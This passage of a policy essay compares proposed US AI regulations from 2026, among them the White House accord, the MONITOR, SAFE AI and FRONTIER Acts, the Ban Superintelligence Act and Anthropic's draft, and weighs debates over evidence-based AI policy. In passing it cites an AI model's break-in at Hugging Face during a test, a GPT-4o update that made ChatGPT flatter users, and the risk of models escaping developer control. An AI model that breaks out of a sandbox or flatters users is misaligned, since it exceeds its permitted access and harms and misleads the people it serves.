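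The accord had no dates at first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies have since agreed to. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

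These commitments don't define a dangerous model. Each company adopts its own controls and the auditor assesses whether they work, so an auditor could find that a company had followed weak rules. The audit could still be valuable if the findings became public, because much of what is known about the accidents of 2026 comes from the companies involved. The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" later.

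The federal government has a testing centre in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that a White House office recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, although the centre is supposed to be independent. Its independence would matter more if testers gained the power to block a product, because a president who could influence the results could help a favoured company or hold back its rival.

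### Four bills and a test for danger

By December 2026 members of Congress had proposed several ways to require such reviews. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of the bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stricter state laws in place.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is closest to drug approval because it would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations, not the government, would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. But the accord requires no approval, so a licence would be a large legal change even if companies already show new models to federal testers. A licence would also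 put the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to wait if the evidence were unclear.

The SAFE AI Act, a draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the public or the companies' own staff used them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, says developers should show that "they've done their homework before those systems go into wide use" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which could cover break-ins like the one at Hugging Face.

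Evaluators inside a company would see test results when the company does, which is one of the conditions that make drug approval work. The draft would also let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models gain ability. This resembles the hard limit on development that Koh and Sanguanmoo propose.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent verifiers, but it sets no binding federal safety standards, so it leaves more room for disagreement about which results should stop a release. The July 2026 version covered developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. According to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), they would have to report critical safety incidents and publish a report on the abilities and risks of each new or substantially modified model by the time they deployed it.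 Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they used only internally. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, large developers, those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need an independent audit every year.

The Ban Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez support, would apply earliest. Wilkins (2026) explains in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that companies would need a permit to work on "advanced" AI. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would decide what counts as advanced and could change that threshold. It would also have full access to the companies' computers and buildings. The worst offenders could go to prison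 for 20 years.

A permit required before development cannot depend on tests of the model, because the model does not exist yet. Officials would have to judge from the company's safety plans, the computing power it planned to use, or earlier models. That suits people who think even one test of superintelligence could be fatal. But officials would be deciding when they had the least evidence, and a department free to redefine "advanced" could stop harmless work without showing what had changed.

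Anthropic's draft bill defines danger much more exactly. The government could block a model that posed a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

| Proposal | Evidence about danger | When testers gather it | Who can stop the model |
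|---|---|---|---|
| Scherer's agency | Test results that the developer submits | Before certification | Nobody, but uncertified systems face strict liability |
| White House accord | An auditor's view of the company's own controls | No fixed stage | The company |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent evaluations, with no binding federal standards | Around release, then in audits and incident reports (July version) | The government |
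| MONITOR Act | Independent evaluations | Before release | The government, by refusing a licence |
| SAFE AI Act | Government tests against federal standards | Before internal use and before release | The commerce secretary |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | Whether the planned system counts as "advanced" | Before development | A new department, by refusing a permit |
| Anthropic's draft | Risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Before launch | The government |

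### Would the bills have caught the earlier failures?

A licence required only at release would not have covered the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators could have examined that model before staff used it. But the break-in happened during a test, so the evaluators would have needed a stronger sandbox than OpenAI's.

All the bills would have more trouble with the GPT-4o update, which was a new version of a model already on sale. A regulator would first have had to decide whether a change in training that made ChatGPT flatter people was a substantial modification. If it wasn't, the update would have reached the public unchecked. If it was, an approval system would have had to keep up with OpenAI, which produced five major updates in a year. Reviewing five updates one at a time, at three months each, would take 15 months. Anthropic's definition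 would exclude the harm, however many users died by suicide, because the harm came from ordinary conversation and not from a weapon, an attack or an escape.

These bills mainly address frontier models and large dangers, so they can't fairly be expected to solve every problem with chatbots. But the comparison with drug regulation shows how much the value of testing depends on which dangers a regulator tests for. Drug regulators look for liver damage because they have seen so much of it. An AI regulator that looked only for weapons and hacking would miss widespread delusions among chatbot users.

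Testing also takes people and time. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a compulsory federal evaluation before release. The evaluation could not block a model, and a developer could ignore it if the evaluators missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that such a rule binds developers only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to keep up. The power to block a release helps, but it does not give overworked testers more time, and Apollo Research had only three days with GPT-6 Astra.

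The institute also notes that officials are still arguing over which incidents companies must report under a 2022 law on cyberattacks, four years after Congress passed it. The SAFE AI Act has a similar timing problem. The commerce secretary could halt a dangerous model almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law, by which time a company that releases a model every quarter would have released six.

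No bill has passed, and any still pending when this Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Republican leaders may prefer something narrower. In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a bill that would require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that companies could challenge such a decision in federal court and that the bill would override state AI laws. The right to challenge would force the government to explain its evidence, which is useful protection against a biased or careless regulator, but it would also make uncertain evidence less likely to stop a release.

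### Who has to produce the evidence

All these bills assume that the government should act before anyone has proved serious harm, and many critics reject that assumption. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, he asked for rules "rooted in science and fact". Members of Congress who opposed the bill had written that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of such risks are of little use because there is no past data to check them against.

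In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell warn that this demand can postpone regulation indefinitely. Companies control much of the evidence and publish what suits them. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong with Bing's chatbot. Researchers also study what they can measure easily, so crude prejudice in a model gets more attention than subtle prejudice. A dangerous system can also work well until it fails. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made it easier for engineers to disregard warnings.

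The paper also compares recent calls for more research with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which kept asking for further study long after the evidence was strong. That history is a reason to check who is asking. The paper reports that five of the seventeen signatories of one prominent call for evidence-based policy had business affiliations that the article did not disclose. But the history doesn't show that the argument is wrong, because evidence about tobacco was already plentiful in 1965, whereas evidence about AI catastrophes was thin in 2024.

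Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what a company may build or sell, from process rules, which make the company examine its system, keep records and show them to others. Casper and colleagues' 15 goals for regulators include registering models, requiring independent risk assessments, collecting reports after deployment and protecting employees who reveal dangers. If courts can later obtain the records, a company that knew of a danger and ignored it will find it harder to defend itself. Process rules need much less proof of harm in advance, because their purpose is to find out whether a system is harmful.

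Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, replies that governments should not depart from existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people could already do with computers. If one novice in 1,000 could make a poison with a search engine and two in 1,000 could with a chatbot, the marginal risk is one in 1,000. A regulator who looked only at the chatbot would count both and might ban a useful product for a danger that exists anyway. In their article calling for evidence-based policy, Bommasani and colleagues ask for strong evidence only before "highly committal policy", and they support a registry, incident reports and monitoring. They could probably agree with Casper's group on many process rules, though Casper and colleagues complain that the article doesn't specify what regulators should do about such rules.

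Process rules still have limits. Paperwork costs money, so a rule that suits OpenAI could burden a small firm, which is one reason the July FRONTIER Act has tiers. And if reports reveal a danger, someone needs the authority to stop the model. A regulator that asks for that authority only after the reports arrive may get it too late.

Casado's standard is also easier to meet before release than he implies. Researchers can measure a chatbot's marginal help with a dangerous task by comparing volunteers who have the chatbot with volunteers who have only a search engine. Phase 3 drug trials similarly compare a drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. But drug law requires the company to run the trial before it can sell the drug. Casado would leave existing rules in place until somebody understands the marginal risk, so a company would lose nothing by never running the comparison.
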